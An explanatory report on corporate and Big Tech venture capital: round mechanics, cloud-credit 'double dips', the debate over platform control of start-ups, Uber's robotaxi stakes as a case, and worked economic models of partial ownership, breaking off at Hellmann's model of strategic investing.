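# Big Tech venture capital and dependent start-ups, with Uber's autonomous-vehicle investments as a case

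## How venture capital works and why large platforms supply it

Venture capital is money that investors put into young, unlisted companies in exchange for shares. Start-ups use it while they are spending more than they earn, when most banks would refuse them a loan because they have no steady income or property to pledge. Specialised funds have traditionally supplied most of this money, but large operating companies supply it too. Platforms, which connect two or more groups of users, such as riders and drivers, and set the terms on which they deal, are prominent among these companies. The five Big Tech companies, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, have together bought minority stakes in a very large number of start-ups, many of them in artificial intelligence and transport. Economists and competition authorities disagree about whether such stakes win the investor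 a position in a new market and whether they weaken competition there.

### From the first cheque to the exit

A venture capital fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years. Pension funds, university endowments and rich families supply the money. The firm that manages the fund picks the companies, typically charges 2% a year and keeps 20% of the profits. Most of its picks will disappoint. The yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of American venture firms, cites research in which about 34% of early investments ended in total loss (NVCA, 2026). A few winners therefore have to make up for the rest, and the managers need to turn those winners into cash before the fund closes.

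Start-ups raise venture capital in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, Series A pays for turning a product with some customers into a business, and Series B and C pay for expansion. Further rounds may follow. In 2025, investors valued the median American start-up, before counting the new money, at $16 million in a seed round, $49 million at Series A and $147 million at Series B. Raising money in rounds protects investors because they see results before they put in more. It also means that founders rarely go more than a couple of years before they need an investor's consent to continue.

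Each round sets a price for the company. Suppose the founders hold 8 million shares, and a fund agrees to invest $10 million at a "pre-money" valuation of $40 million, or $5 a share. The company issues 2 million new shares to the fund, which now owns 20% of a company with a "post-money" valuation of $50 million. Two years later a second investor puts in $30 million at a pre-money valuation of $120 million. With 10 million existing shares, the price is $12 a share, so the company issues another 2.5 million. The founders' portion has dropped from 80% to 64%, although they have sold no shares. They accept this dilution because the value of their stake has risen from $40 million (80% of $50 million) to $96 million (64% of $150 million).

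Venture investors usually receive preferred stock, while founders hold ordinary shares. Preferred stock comes with a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold, investors can take their original money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the simplest version, each investor takes either its money back or its percentage of the sale price, whichever is larger.

| Holder | Stake after Series A | Stake after Series B | Payout if the company sells for $60m | Payout if it sells for $300m |
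|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 80% | 64% | $20m | $192m |
| Series A investor ($10m) | 20% | 16% | $10m | $48m |
| Series B investor ($30m) | none | 20% | $30m | $60m |

The preference makes no difference if the company sells for $300 million, but if it sells for $60 million, the founders collect a third of the price despite owning 64% of the company. The preference also explains why a headline valuation overstates what a start-up is worth, since it multiplies the price of the newest and best-protected shares by the number of all shares. Gornall and Strebulaev, two economists whose work NVCA cites, put the average overstatement at about 50%. Round sizes can also mislead. The AI developer Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier, according to *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by the data firm PitchBook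 and the trade body NVCA.

Preferred shares also give investors a say in how the company is run. Several investors usually share a round, and one of them leads it, negotiates the price and takes a seat on the board. Holders of preferred shares typically get vetoes over new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter. A smaller investor may settle for an observer seat, which lets it attend board meetings and read the board papers but not vote. For a purely financial fund, this is a poor substitute for a board seat, but for a company in a neighbouring line of business, access to the papers may be the most useful part of the deal.

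Investors get their money out at the exit, when the start-up lists on a stock exchange or is sold. Of 1,463 exits by American venture-backed companies in 2025, NVCA counted 1,396 mergers and acquisitions and only 49 stock-market listings. The listings were much larger, so the two routes produced similar sums ($109.0 billion in disclosed sale prices and $105.2 billion in listings). The median company that listed did so 7.85 years after its first venture round, the longest wait on record. A start-up that lists normally remains independent, while one that is sold may end up inside the firm it might otherwise have challenged.

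### When the investor is an operating company

Corporate venture capital (CVC) is minority investment in start-ups by an operating company rather than by a fund that invests only for financial return. The company may invest directly or through a dedicated unit, as Alphabet does with Google Ventures. A minority stake gives the investor less than half of the votes, but it can carry contractual rights to information, consultation or exclusivity that go well beyond what its size suggests.

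The money comes from the parent's own balance sheet. A corporate investor has no pension funds to repay and no ten-year deadline, so it can in principle wait longer than a fund can. But its supply of money depends on how the parent is doing. *Dancing with the Giants* (Wang, 2024), a study of 1,941 corporate funds, bases its statistical method on this dependence. When one of the parent's other businesses has a bad year, the venture arm has less to spend, whatever the merits of the start-ups. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. PitchBook-NVCA attribute a fall in corporate deal-making to companies hoarding cash to meet their own AI costs.

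Companies also invest in start-ups for strategic reasons. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists exposure to new technologies, access to new markets and connections with innovative firms. It also describes a growing practice of "ecosystem investment", in which a company backs start-ups whose products make its own more useful. For example, the maker of a phone operating system gains when other people write good apps for it. Wang adds that the parent company may also want to soften competition from the start-up itself.

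A corporate parent can also provide support in kind, such as help from its engineers or sales force, or access to its customers. The large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) can offer credits, which start-ups spend on computing in the investor's data centres. Independent venture firms hand out cloud credits as well, but they have to get them from a cloud company. The cloud company pays only what the service costs to run, and it gains a customer whose software is built around its systems and may be awkward to move.

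In AI this has grown into a much larger arrangement. The NVCA describes a loop in which a cloud company invests billions in an AI developer, and the developer commits much of the money to renting computers from the same cloud company, which books the payments as revenue. Industry estimates suggest that up to 30% of the value of AI deals in 2025 involved some version of this. Part of the appeal is that the stake costs the cloud company less than the amount it invests. Suppose it invests $1 billion, the developer spends $600 million of that on the investor's cloud, and the service costs $300 million to provide. The stake has then cost the investor $700 million, whereas a pension fund would have paid the full $1 billion. The real saving is smaller if the developer would have rented the same computers anyway, or if the cloud company had to turn away other customers to serve it.

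Corporate investors took part in 21.1% of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The rounds they joined made up 82.6% of the money invested. (Both figures cover only deals whose investors are known.) The second figure includes the full value of every round that a corporation joined, so it is not the share of capital that corporations supplied, and a few very large AI rounds push it up. The share of deals is a better guide to how common corporate investment is for an ordinary start-up.

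Corporate venture capital (CVC) comes from a small number of companies. The OECD paper *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026) tracked 240 CVC programmes in Europe and North America, which belong to just 116 corporations. The OECD estimates that they account for about 80% of all CVC activity.

### Buying a stake or buying the company

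Alphabet's 2021 accounts illustrate the trade-off. Wang reports that the company completed four majority acquisitions that year for a total of $2,618 million, while Google Ventures made 120 minority investments for about $1,822 million, an average of about $15 million each. Alphabet therefore made thirty times as many minority investments as acquisitions for about 70% of the money. The minority investments equaled 7.4% of what it spent on buildings, servers and other capital equipment.

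The figure for the stakes is an estimate. Start-ups publish the size of a round but seldom how much each investor paid, so Wang assumed that all investors in a round paid equal amounts. Lead investors usually pay more than the others, so the true sum is higher if Google Ventures led many of its rounds and lower if it mostly joined rounds led by others. The 120 deals also exclude investments by Alphabet's other arms, including its growth fund CapitalG. The average acquisition price of about $650 million is not very informative, since a single purchase, the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit for about $2.1 billion, seems to account for most of the total. The basic contrast is large enough to hold despite these problems.

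The extra money spent on buying a start-up outright, rather than taking a minority stake, mostly buys control. An owner can replace the managers, redirect the engineers, fold the product into its own or shut it down, but it also takes on all of the start-up's losses. A minority investor can lose no more than it put in. With a holding under about 20%, it also does not normally have to report a share of the start-up's losses in its own accounts, which is attractive when the start-up burns hundreds of millions a year. But it has to rely on persuasion. The founders and the other shareholders can outvote it, the start-up can take money from its rivals, and each new funding round dilutes its stake unless it buys more shares.

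Small stakes also usually avoid merger notification. American law requires buyers to notify the competition authorities of larger deals and wait before closing them. Under the 2026 thresholds, a deal that leaves the buyer holding $133.9 million or less of the target needs no notification, and one that leaves it with more than $535.5 million always does unless an exemption applies, according to a law firm's guide, Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. In between, the answer depends on the size of the two companies. A $15 million stake is far below the lower threshold. Holdings of generally 10% or less are also exempt if the investor is passive, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026) explains. An investor with a board seat would struggle to qualify as passive, so this exemption is harder to use for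 large stakes that bring influence.

European merger review depends more on the buyer's influence over the company than on the size of the deal. The European Union's merger rules apply only when the buyer gains control, meaning "decisive influence", and most venture stakes fall short of that. Britain's rules have a lower threshold, "material influence". A full review can delay a deal and lead to conditions. Google announced its purchase of Fitbit in November 2019 and closed it in January 2021, after the European Commission had investigated in depth and obtained promises about the use of health data.

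American authorities can challenge the purchase of even a small stake in a company if it may substantially lessen competition. They also enforce a rule against one firm's representatives sitting on the boards of competing companies, and Wang notes that the Department of Justice has recently tightened its enforcement of that rule. But unlike larger purchases, small stakes don't have to be reported beforehand, so the authorities must first find out about them.

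### The dispute, and why Uber is a good test

One school of economists, associated with Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, sees these stakes as part of a network that the platform organises and draws rent from. Rent here means income above what competition would allow, earned by controlling access to something scarce such as computing power or data. In their view, the size of the shareholding hardly matters, because contracts and infrastructure tie the start-up to the platform. Others see the stakes as useful finance, which gives a young firm money and expertise it could not easily get elsewhere, from an investor that wants it to succeed. The OECD credits corporate investors with making a start-up's technology more visible, but worries that start-ups may lock themselves into a single company's ecosystem. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the investment.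 If the start-up would have folded, the investment helped it, but if it would have found other backers and grown into a rival, the investment may have prevented competition. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so it is useful to study a case in which the investor's motive is clear and its deals can be traced.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, is such a case. It is a platform, since it connects riders with drivers and sets the terms, but it is not one of the five Big Tech companies and has no cloud business that could make a start-up dependent on it. It has an obvious reason to invest, because it agreed in December 2020 to give up its own self-driving unit, and other companies have since put robotaxis (vehicles that carry paying passengers with no human driver) on public roads. The best known is Alphabet's Waymo, which has its own app and could therefore reach Uber's customers without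 Uber. Buying Waymo is hardly an option, since PitchBook-NVCA puts its last valuation at $126 billion. Stakes in smaller developers are a cheaper way for Uber to seek a foothold in the new market, such as a guaranteed supply of vehicles, access to the technology or an option to buy.

Uber's investments are also well documented. Uber has been a listed company since 2019 and must disclose its important investments to shareholders. It and its partners tend to announce how many vehicles they plan and in which cities, so readers can check later whether the cars arrived and whether they also appeared on rival apps. Uber's investments are not evidence of how dependence on an investor's cloud works, which has to come from the AI developers. Uber has itself received money from a large platform, as Google Ventures was one of its early shareholders before Alphabet and Uber became rivals in self-driving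 cars.

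## How a platform can control and profit from firms it does not own

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, a Danish economist known for his work on national innovation systems, argue that a platform has power over start-ups because it holds what they need, chiefly data, computing power and the knowledge of how separate pieces of research fit together. Lemley and Wansley, two American law professors, raise a similar concern from antitrust law. In *Coopting Disruption*, they argue that the five Big Tech companies use investments, among other tools, to identify and neutralize future rivals.

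### Who does the research and who keeps the results

Rikap and Lundvall (2022), in *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, describe how Amazon, Google and Microsoft do much of their research themselves but also split projects into parts and leave many of the parts to universities, start-ups and volunteer programmers. Rikap (2024), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, explains that this works better in software and drug discovery than in heavy manufacturing. Software and drug research is easier to divide because the knowledge is not tied to a particular machine.

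Suppose a platform wants to sell a voice assistant to hospitals. A university team works on recognising speech in noisy rooms, a start-up writes the software that connects the assistant to patient records, and outside programmers fix bugs in a shared code library. The platform sets the general aim, lets the partners decide how to reach it, and supplies the language model and the computers. Each partner becomes expert in its own part and may not know who is making the other parts. Only the platform can put them together. If the start-up's software fails, the start-up may fold, while the platform looks for another supplier.

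Rikap and Lundvall name the layers of this arrangement. An "innovation circuit" is everyone who works on one innovation. An "innovation network" is the organisations that the platform repeatedly works with on a given technology. A corporate innovation system is all of these networks plus the platform's own laboratories, which one dominant firm organises and controls, taking most of the gains. An earlier economist, Ove Granstrand, used the term for any set of actors that matter to a company's innovation, and Rikap and Lundvall added the dominance. Because their definition includes control, calling a platform and its partners a corporate innovation system already asserts that the platform controls them, and that claim needs separate evidence.

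The platform keeps the combined result as secret code or data, or patents it. Drug companies rely on patents, while software companies rely more on secrecy (only 15% of scientific papers on AI disclosed their code, according to a 2020 survey that Rikap cites). Rikap and Lundvall call this "knowledge predation", in which a stronger firm takes knowledge that it produced with others and turns it into its own property. Their main evidence is that the companies write papers with many partners but share hardly any patents with them. Amazon, for example, had written papers with more than 750 organisations but co-owned only 13 of its roughly 10,000 patents with other companies. The contrast suggests predation, but most academic papers never lead to a patent, and a university that publishes a finding makes it available to everyone, including Amazon.

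A company that does this year after year becomes an intellectual monopoly, a firm whose lasting profits rest on exclusive control of knowledge and data, much of it produced with others. It brings out its next innovation before competitors catch up, so it keeps earning the extra profit that, in the usual textbook account, lasts only until competitors copy the product. Past profits pay for more research, and the firm's existing knowledge makes it easier to use what others discover.

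Data strengthens this advantage. Borrowing from the economists Durand and Milberg, Rikap and Lundvall describe a "data rent" as the income a company earns because it has gathered data that others lack and can use it to innovate faster. Google's search records improve its search engine, which brings more users and therefore more records. A company also needs computers and algorithms to learn from its data, which is one reason the argument focuses on firms that own large clouds.

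The idea of an intellectual monopoly goes back to the Italian economist Ugo Pagano. Pagano and Rossi (2009), in *The Crash of the Knowledge Economy*, argued that such monopolies had discouraged investment and thereby helped cause the financial crisis. Pagano (2014), in *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism*, described a new kind of capitalism in which some firms rank above others because they own much of the knowledge the others need for production. He focused mainly on patents and copyright, and gave a large role to the 1994 international agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Rikap (2022), in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, credits him with the phrase and lists what later writers added: taking partners' knowledge, gathering data, and having exclusive knowledge of how to reassemble work spread over many firms.

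These additions changed the theory a good deal. Pagano's monopolist owns a legal right that anyone can look up, whereas Rikap's may own no patents, which makes the theory fit software better but also makes it harder to test. It has still gained a following. *Power, Knowledge and Technology in a Finite World* (Cirillo, Durand and colleagues, 2025) introduces a journal issue devoted to it. Rikap published a book-length version, *The Rulers*, in 2026, which Christiaens reviews in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*.

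### The channels of control

Rikap applied the theory to venture capital in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report for the British think tank Common Wealth. She calls the result "control beyond ownership", meaning power over another firm's decisions without a majority of its shares. The report and the academic papers describe five main ways a platform gains this control.

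A cloud company can identify growing start-ups early, without owning shares in them, by seeing which customers are suddenly using more computing and which services they use. Rikap and Lundvall say that Amazon spotted four start-ups this way (Yieldex, Sonian, Engine Yard and Animoto), all of which received seed money. Their claim rests on one news report from 2011, which shows that the method is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Owning a stake also gives the platform access to a start-up's accounts and plans, and direct contact with its founder. Lemley and Wansley point out that a corporate investor can learn a lot even from start-ups it turns down, because founders explain their technology and their rivals when they pitch, and venture investors do not normally sign confidentiality agreements.

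According to Common Wealth, Microsoft pushed OpenAI in 2022 to stop work on more advanced models and instead build an application, which became ChatGPT, on its existing model. If so, a minority investor redirected the research of a leading AI laboratory. But Lemley and Wansley report that OpenAI planned ChatGPT as a modest research preview to gather feedback, which seems inconsistent with Microsoft having ordered a major commercial product.

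Platforms also steer university research, but more gently. Amazon received over 800 applications to a call for research proposals and funded 49, so many academics had shaped a project to Amazon's interests without receiving any money. In interviews that Rikap and Lundvall cite, researchers with such grants said the companies avoided discussing new products with them and did not usually share the profits.

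Common Wealth treats cloud credits as venture capital with a restriction on how it is spent. The credits tie the start-up's software to one cloud and let the platform see which projects are succeeding. A spending commitment goes further, because the start-up promises to spend a fixed sum on one cloud over several years, even if a cheaper one becomes available.

Some firms also depend on a cloud platform to reach customers. Rikap counted 6,783 companies registered as partners of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in January 2023, of which 2,374 offered only one service there. Amazon had to approve their price changes, which took one to three months, and it advised them to specialise. Rikap worries that a firm specialising in one small part of the cloud never learns to build a rival cloud, although most small firms are advised to specialise anyway. Elastic is her stronger example.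 Its search software became popular on AWS, and Amazon then launched its own version under a confusingly similar name. Elastic survived but had to compete with the company that ran the platform.

Hiring gives platforms control over the supply of AI researchers more than over any particular start-up. Gofman and Jin, whom Common Wealth cites, found that AI professors were leaving North American universities for industry in fast-growing numbers, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft taking the most. Others keep their university post and work part-time for a platform. Rikap found such double affiliations at around 100 universities and public research bodies, in a sample drawn from 14 leading AI conferences. Control through hiring can also become very direct. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to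 follow. Over 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave in.

That episode shows the limits of Microsoft's power as well as its extent, though Common Wealth, like Lemley and Wansley, treats it as proof of that power. A company under Microsoft's control would probably not have fired the chief executive Microsoft wanted. Microsoft instead had a credible threat, which worked because the employees were already willing to leave.

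**Exclusive access.** A platform can ask for exclusive access to a start-up's technology in return for investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model the following year. Outsiders could pay to send the model questions and receive answers, but only Microsoft could use the model itself. Common Wealth adds that Microsoft had the technology behind ChatGPT months before the public did, and that the agreement then in force kept OpenAI from offering ChatGPT through other clouds. This is the easiest of the five channels to check because the terms have to be written into a contract, and official inquiries have since examined contracts of this kind.

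### How the money comes back

Common Wealth calls it a "double dip" when a start-up spends an investor's money on the investor's own cloud.

A platform might invest $1 billion in a start-up that spends $700 million of it on the platform's cloud. If the platform's gross margin (the share of each sale left after the direct cost of providing the service) is 50%, it keeps $350 million of that spending, so the stake costs it $650 million net. In general, if the start-up spends a share *s* of an investment *I* on the platform's cloud, and the gross margin is *m*, the net cost is *I* × (1 − *s* × *m*).

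A platform can outbid a purely financial investor for the same shares when the start-up spends part of the investment on the platform's cloud services. If the start-up always spends 70% of the investment this way, the platform could invest $1,538 million before its net cost reached $1,000 million.

The advantage shrinks if the start-up would have rented some of the computing from this platform anyway.

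| Cloud spending the platform would have won without the stake | Extra margin from the deal | Net cost of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350m | $650m |
| $400m | $150m | $850m |
| $700m | None | $1,000m |

The margin also arrives only as the bills fall due, perhaps over several years, while the investment may go out at once.

Whether the start-up loses by this arrangement depends on what other cloud companies would have offered. It has sold $1,000 million of shares for $300 million that it can spend freely and $700 million of computing at the platform's price. If another cloud would have sold it the same computing for $600 million, it has in effect received $900 million. But if several cloud companies want the stake, each can offer more for the shares because it knows that part of the money will come back. The start-up would then get some of the cloud company's profit on the computing.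 The arrangement therefore looks like control only if the start-up had no alternative. With three large clouds bidding, it could just as well be a discount that the platforms give to win a customer.

### The case from antitrust law

Lemley and Wansley argue that the five tech giants have stayed dominant because they have learned to "coopt" newcomers. IBM gave way to Microsoft, and Microsoft lost the browser market to newcomers, but in January 2024 they could find no company that had used a new technology to threaten any of the five in twenty years. This is puzzling because large firms are supposed to be bad at radical innovation. One reason is what the economist Kenneth Arrow described as the "replacement effect": a firm that already earns $100 million from an old product gains only $20 million by replacing it with one that earns $120 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $120 million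 and so has more reason to try.

Lemley and Wansley describe four steps a dominant company can take to control start-ups. First, it invests in them, and keeps on good terms with the leading venture funds, to learn which start-ups might become threats and to nudge them towards products that don't compete with its own. Second, it controls access to resources the start-ups need, such as its user data or its network. Third, it asks for regulation, which a big firm can afford to comply with more easily than a small one. Fourth, it buys any start-up that becomes a threat anyway. In a short version of the paper, Lemley and Wansley (2024) compare the investment stage to a "reconnaissance network".

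The evidence is much stronger for access and acquisition, where they can quote the companies' own records, than for investment. Facebook, now Meta, cut off the messaging app MessageMe from its user data once the app had grown large enough to look like a competitor. A Facebook manager proposed sorting app developers into existing competitors, possible future competitors, and firms whose business models suited Facebook's. In 2012 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that networks such as Instagram "could be very disruptive to us", shortly before Facebook bought Instagram. There is no such document on investment. They note that Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google in 2023 and find it "hard to imagine" that there were no strings attached, which is reasonable but remains a suspicion.

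Their case study of self-driving cars is more revealing because the investors were mostly carmakers. Ford promised $1 billion to the robotaxi developer Argo AI in 2017 and later shut it down to concentrate on driver-assistance features, which make an ordinary car more attractive to buy. Alphabet had no car sales to protect and carried on with Waymo. They conclude that a tech giant can be a "white knight" for new technology in industries it does not dominate. If that is right, the same kind of stake could help or harm competition, depending on what the investor stands to lose. But Argo's closure may not show suppression, because by their own account the technology was taking longer and needing more money than the carmakers could tolerate, which would have been reason enough to stop.

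Lemley and Wansley propose a remedy for each step:

- **Board seats.** The existing ban on competitors sharing directors or officers exempts companies with very small competing sales, which covers most young start-ups. They would extend it to firms that are only planning to compete, to lower-ranking managers, and to board observers.
- **Data and networks.** A dominant platform that sells access to some outside firms would have to offer comparable terms to others, unless it had a reason unrelated to competition, such as privacy. Only state and federal governments could sue, to keep disappointed business partners out of court.
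- **Regulation.** Lawmakers should be suspicious when big companies ask for rules, avoid limits on who may enter a market, and consider exempting small firms for a time.
- **Acquisitions.** The authorities would announce that they will challenge any purchase by the five giants of a start-up working on a listed technology, beginning with generative AI and virtual reality. The companies could still win by showing that the start-up would fail alone and that nobody else was in a position to buy it.

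None of these measures would do much about the money that returns to the platform through cloud contracts. A start-up that signs a long contract has not been refused access to anything, and the platform may have no one on its board. Common Wealth instead calls for public datasets and a public research institution, so that developers have an alternative to the platforms.

In Rikap's theory, the platform wants its start-ups to survive, keep inventing and pay it rent, whereas Lemley and Wansley think it wants to divert or buy those that threaten it. The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) notes that corporate stakes were long thought to lead to a takeover by the investor. Berger and colleagues find that start-ups with corporate backing are more likely to be bought, but by a firm other than the investor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stake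 is the first step towards a purchase, although Lemley and Wansley allow that an investor may learn from one start-up that it should buy another.

### Four objections

Researchers who study business ecosystems, meaning groups of firms whose products are worth more together, tend to find mutual gain. Lorenzoni and Baden-Fuller argued in 1995 that networks with one firm as their strategic centre grow faster and benefit all their members. Rikap and Lundvall reply that this literature studies how the group creates value and neglects who ends up with it. Their criticism is fair, but both views can be true, since a start-up may double its income while the platform takes 80% of the joint profit. Calling this predation would require showing that the start-up could have done better elsewhere, or that the platform had closed off the alternatives. Even Lemley and Wansley accept that some partnerships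 help everyone. Their example is Cisco, which in the 1990s let venture-backed firms race to solve a networking problem, bought the winner, and used its large sales force to get the product to customers sooner.

Start-ups may also have other funders and use several competing clouds at once, a practice economists call multi-homing, which limits their dependence on any one platform. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another, and Common Wealth's own figures give them 65% of the world cloud market, which leaves about a third to others. The report's claim that start-ups have "no way out" of the big clouds is therefore too strong. Anthropic's 2023 money came from two of the three. Lemley and Wansley see such overlapping stakes as an opening for collusion, but a start-up with two rival backers can also use each one's offer to bargain with the other. Rikap concedes that not every start-up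 is subordinate, and tries to identify the more likely cases by counting firms with five or fewer investors. The filter is sensible, but the data does not include how much each investor paid.

*Rentiership and Intellectual Monopoly in Contemporary Capitalism* (Baines and Hager, 2024), which is broadly sympathetic to the theory, attributes the lack of good measurements to the difficulty of defining rent precisely. Venture capital makes rent even harder to identify because most investments fail. Suppose a platform puts $10 million into each of 100 start-ups, and ninety go bust while ten pay back $150 million each after eight years. Someone who looked only at the ten would see a fifteenfold return and might well call it rent. But on the whole $1,000 million the platform has made 50%, or about 5.2% a year, which is a rather poor return for the risk.

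The platform's profit margin on cloud services more plausibly counts as rent than its gain on the shares, since the platform earns that margin even if the start-up later collapses. But data centres are also risky and expensive to build. Common Wealth argues that an extra copy of software costs almost nothing, so its price is basically rent. That leaves out the cost of writing the software and of developing products that nobody bought. A fairer test would compare what the platform earns with what a cloud company in a competitive market would need to earn to keep building.

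The last objection is that a list of investors doesn't show how much control each one has. Common Wealth mapped the most frequent backers of AI start-ups, found a large technology company in every cluster except those for healthcare, and concluded that these companies control most AI start-ups. The map shows who invested in whom, but not how much they invested or what contractual rights they received. A company with a 2% stake in a start-up and no board seat would appear on it the same way Microsoft does as an investor in OpenAI.

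### What would tell the two readings apart

Those who see control and those who see ordinary finance both expect start-ups with a rich backer to survive longer, use the backer's products, and sometimes be sold, so these outcomes don't help decide which reading is right. Control and ordinary finance look the same from outside as long as the investor's and the start-up's interests align, as they usually do.

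A platform's control over a start-up is easiest to detect when their interests conflict. If a rival cloud provider cut its prices by a third, an independent start-up would move some of its work there, allowing for the cost of moving, while a controlled one would stay put or need its investor's permission first. Another test is whether the start-up will sell to its best customer when that customer is the investor's main competitor. If it sells on normal terms, the investor probably does not control it. Refusals would suggest control, especially if they were common among start-ups with platform money and rare among similar start-ups without it.

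Research projects offer a similar test. If platforms steer start-ups away from the platforms' own markets, start-ups should drop projects that compete with the investor more often after the investment than comparable firms do, and more often than they drop other projects. A general slowdown in research would not show this, since it could have many causes. The share price also helps show whether a start-up accepted an exclusive contract willingly. If the investor paid a much better price in return, the start-up may have been glad to accept, but if the price was ordinary, it probably had few alternatives.

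Most of this evidence is in private contracts and board papers. Outsiders can often check for exclusivity, though, by seeing whether the start-up's product is also sold through the investor's rivals.

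## Economic models of a stake in a rival or a supplier

A company that owns part of another firm receives part of that firm's profit, so it has less reason to hurt that firm. The effect on customers depends mostly on whether the two firms' products are substitutes, which customers choose between, like two ride-hailing apps, or complements, which customers need together, like a car and the software that drives it. A stake in the maker of a substitute tends to raise prices, while a stake in the maker of a complement tends to lower them.

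### The same 20% stake in a rival and in a partner

Suppose two firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1's profit is its margin times its sales, or (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. One more unit earns firm 1 the margin, but it also lowers the price by 1 on everything firm 1 already sells. Firm 1 therefore expands until the margin equals its own output, and firm 2 does the same:

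- Firm 1: 90 − q₁ − q₂ = q₁
- Firm 2: 90 − q₁ − q₂ = q₂

Each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 900.

Now firm 1 buys a right to 20% of firm 2's profit but gets no say in how firm 2 is run (a passive stake). Its income becomes (90 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ + 0.2q₂). A lower price now hurts firm 1 twice, on its own units and on its fifth of firm 2's, so it stops expanding sooner:

- Firm 1: 90 − q₁ − q₂ = q₁ + 0.2q₂
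- Firm 2: 90 − q₁ − q₂ = q₂

Firm 2's condition is still q₁ = 90 − 2q₂. Substituting this into firm 1's condition gives 2.8q₂ = 90, so firm 2 makes about 32.1 units, firm 1 makes about 25.7, and the price rises to about 42.1. Firm 1 has cut its output by 4.3 units, and firm 2 has raised its output by only half as much.

For complements, suppose firm 1 makes the car and firm 2 makes the driving software. Customers need both, the number of buyers is 100 minus the sum of the two prices, p₁ + p₂, and production costs are zero. If firm 1 raises its price by 1, it earns 1 more from each remaining buyer but loses one buyer, who paid it p₁. It therefore raises its price until the number of buyers, 100 − p₁ − p₂, equals p₁. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both charge 33.3 and the customer pays 66.7. This total is higher than the one that would maximize the firms' combined profit, because neither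 firm takes into account the sales the other loses when it raises its price.

With 20% of firm 2, firm 1 loses p₁ + 0.2p₂ whenever a buyer walks away:

- Firm 1: 100 − p₁ − p₂ = p₁ + 0.2p₂
- Firm 2: 100 − p₁ − p₂ = p₂

The equations are the same as before, except that 100 replaces 90 and prices replace quantities. Firm 1 charges about 28.6, firm 2 charges about 35.7, and the total price falls to about 64.3.

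| | Substitutes, no stake | Substitutes, 20% stake | Complements, no stake | Complements, 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price the customer pays | 40 | 42.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| Units sold | 60 | 57.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Profit of firm 1's own business | 900 | 827 | 1,111 | 1,020 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 900 | 1,033 | 1,111 | 1,276 |

Firm 1 may not want to buy the stake at full price. In the substitutes example, the stake raises firm 1's total income from 900 to 1,033, a gain of 133, but the shares are worth 207 (a fifth of firm 2's profit). Firm 2's owners gain because firm 1 competes less aggressively, so they could sell the shares for as little as 73 without being worse off. A single founder might see this and sell at a low price, but scattered shareholders probably would not. Firm 1 would also lose money by paying full price in the complements example, where firm 2 responds to firm 1's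 lower price by raising its own.

The result changes when rivals set prices for similar but not identical products, because one firm's price rise usually encourages the other to follow, and then the stake can pay for itself. *Optimal Cross Holding with Externalities and Strategic Interactions* (Clayton, 2005) lets firms choose their holdings in each other. Firms that benefit from each other's success buy each other's shares. Firms that hurt each other bet against each other's shares, which commits both to compete harder and lowers both firms' profits. Clayton also finds that restricting such holdings would hurt consumers if the number of firms were fixed, although it could draw in new firms.

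All of this assumes that the stake is passive. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, separate the investor's financial interest from its control over the other firm, and the substitutes example shows why. If firm 1 owned 20% of firm 2 and could dictate its output, it would close firm 2 down, because it would earn only a fifth of the margin on each unit firm 2 sold but the whole margin on each unit of its own. Firm 1 would then sell 45 units at a price of 55, as if the two had merged, and firm 2's other shareholders would get nothing. Company law and the other investors would normally prevent this. American authorities have generally not challenged stakes of less than 20% without evidence of control, according to work by Rock and Rubinfeld that Shelegia and Spiegel (2023) cite in *Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*.

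Shelegia and Spiegel's own model covers innovation. Two firms each invest in a project that might cut their unit cost from, say, 10 to 0, and then they compete on price. If only firm 1 succeeds, it cannot charge more than 10, because firm 2 would undercut it. But if firm 2 owns 20% of firm 1, it would rather collect a fifth of firm 1's profit than undercut, until the price reaches 12.5. At that price, undercutting earns firm 2 a margin of 2.5, the same as a fifth of 12.5. The higher price for a successful innovator encourages both firms to invest. But firm 2 already profits from firm 1's success, so it has less reason to develop something that would take that profit away. Consumers can gain or lose, depending on the cost and size of the innovation and on how equal the stakes are.

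These models apply fairly directly to the shares Uber has held in rival ride-hailing companies. They apply less directly to a typical venture stake, because the start-up has few or no sales and the investor cares about what it may become.

### Funding a start-up that could hurt the investor

Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, examines when an entrepreneur should take money from a corporation rather than an independent venture fund. The corporation can offer useful help, but the start-up's success also raises or lowers the profits of the corporation's main business. No contract can fully specify how hard an investor must work for the start-up.

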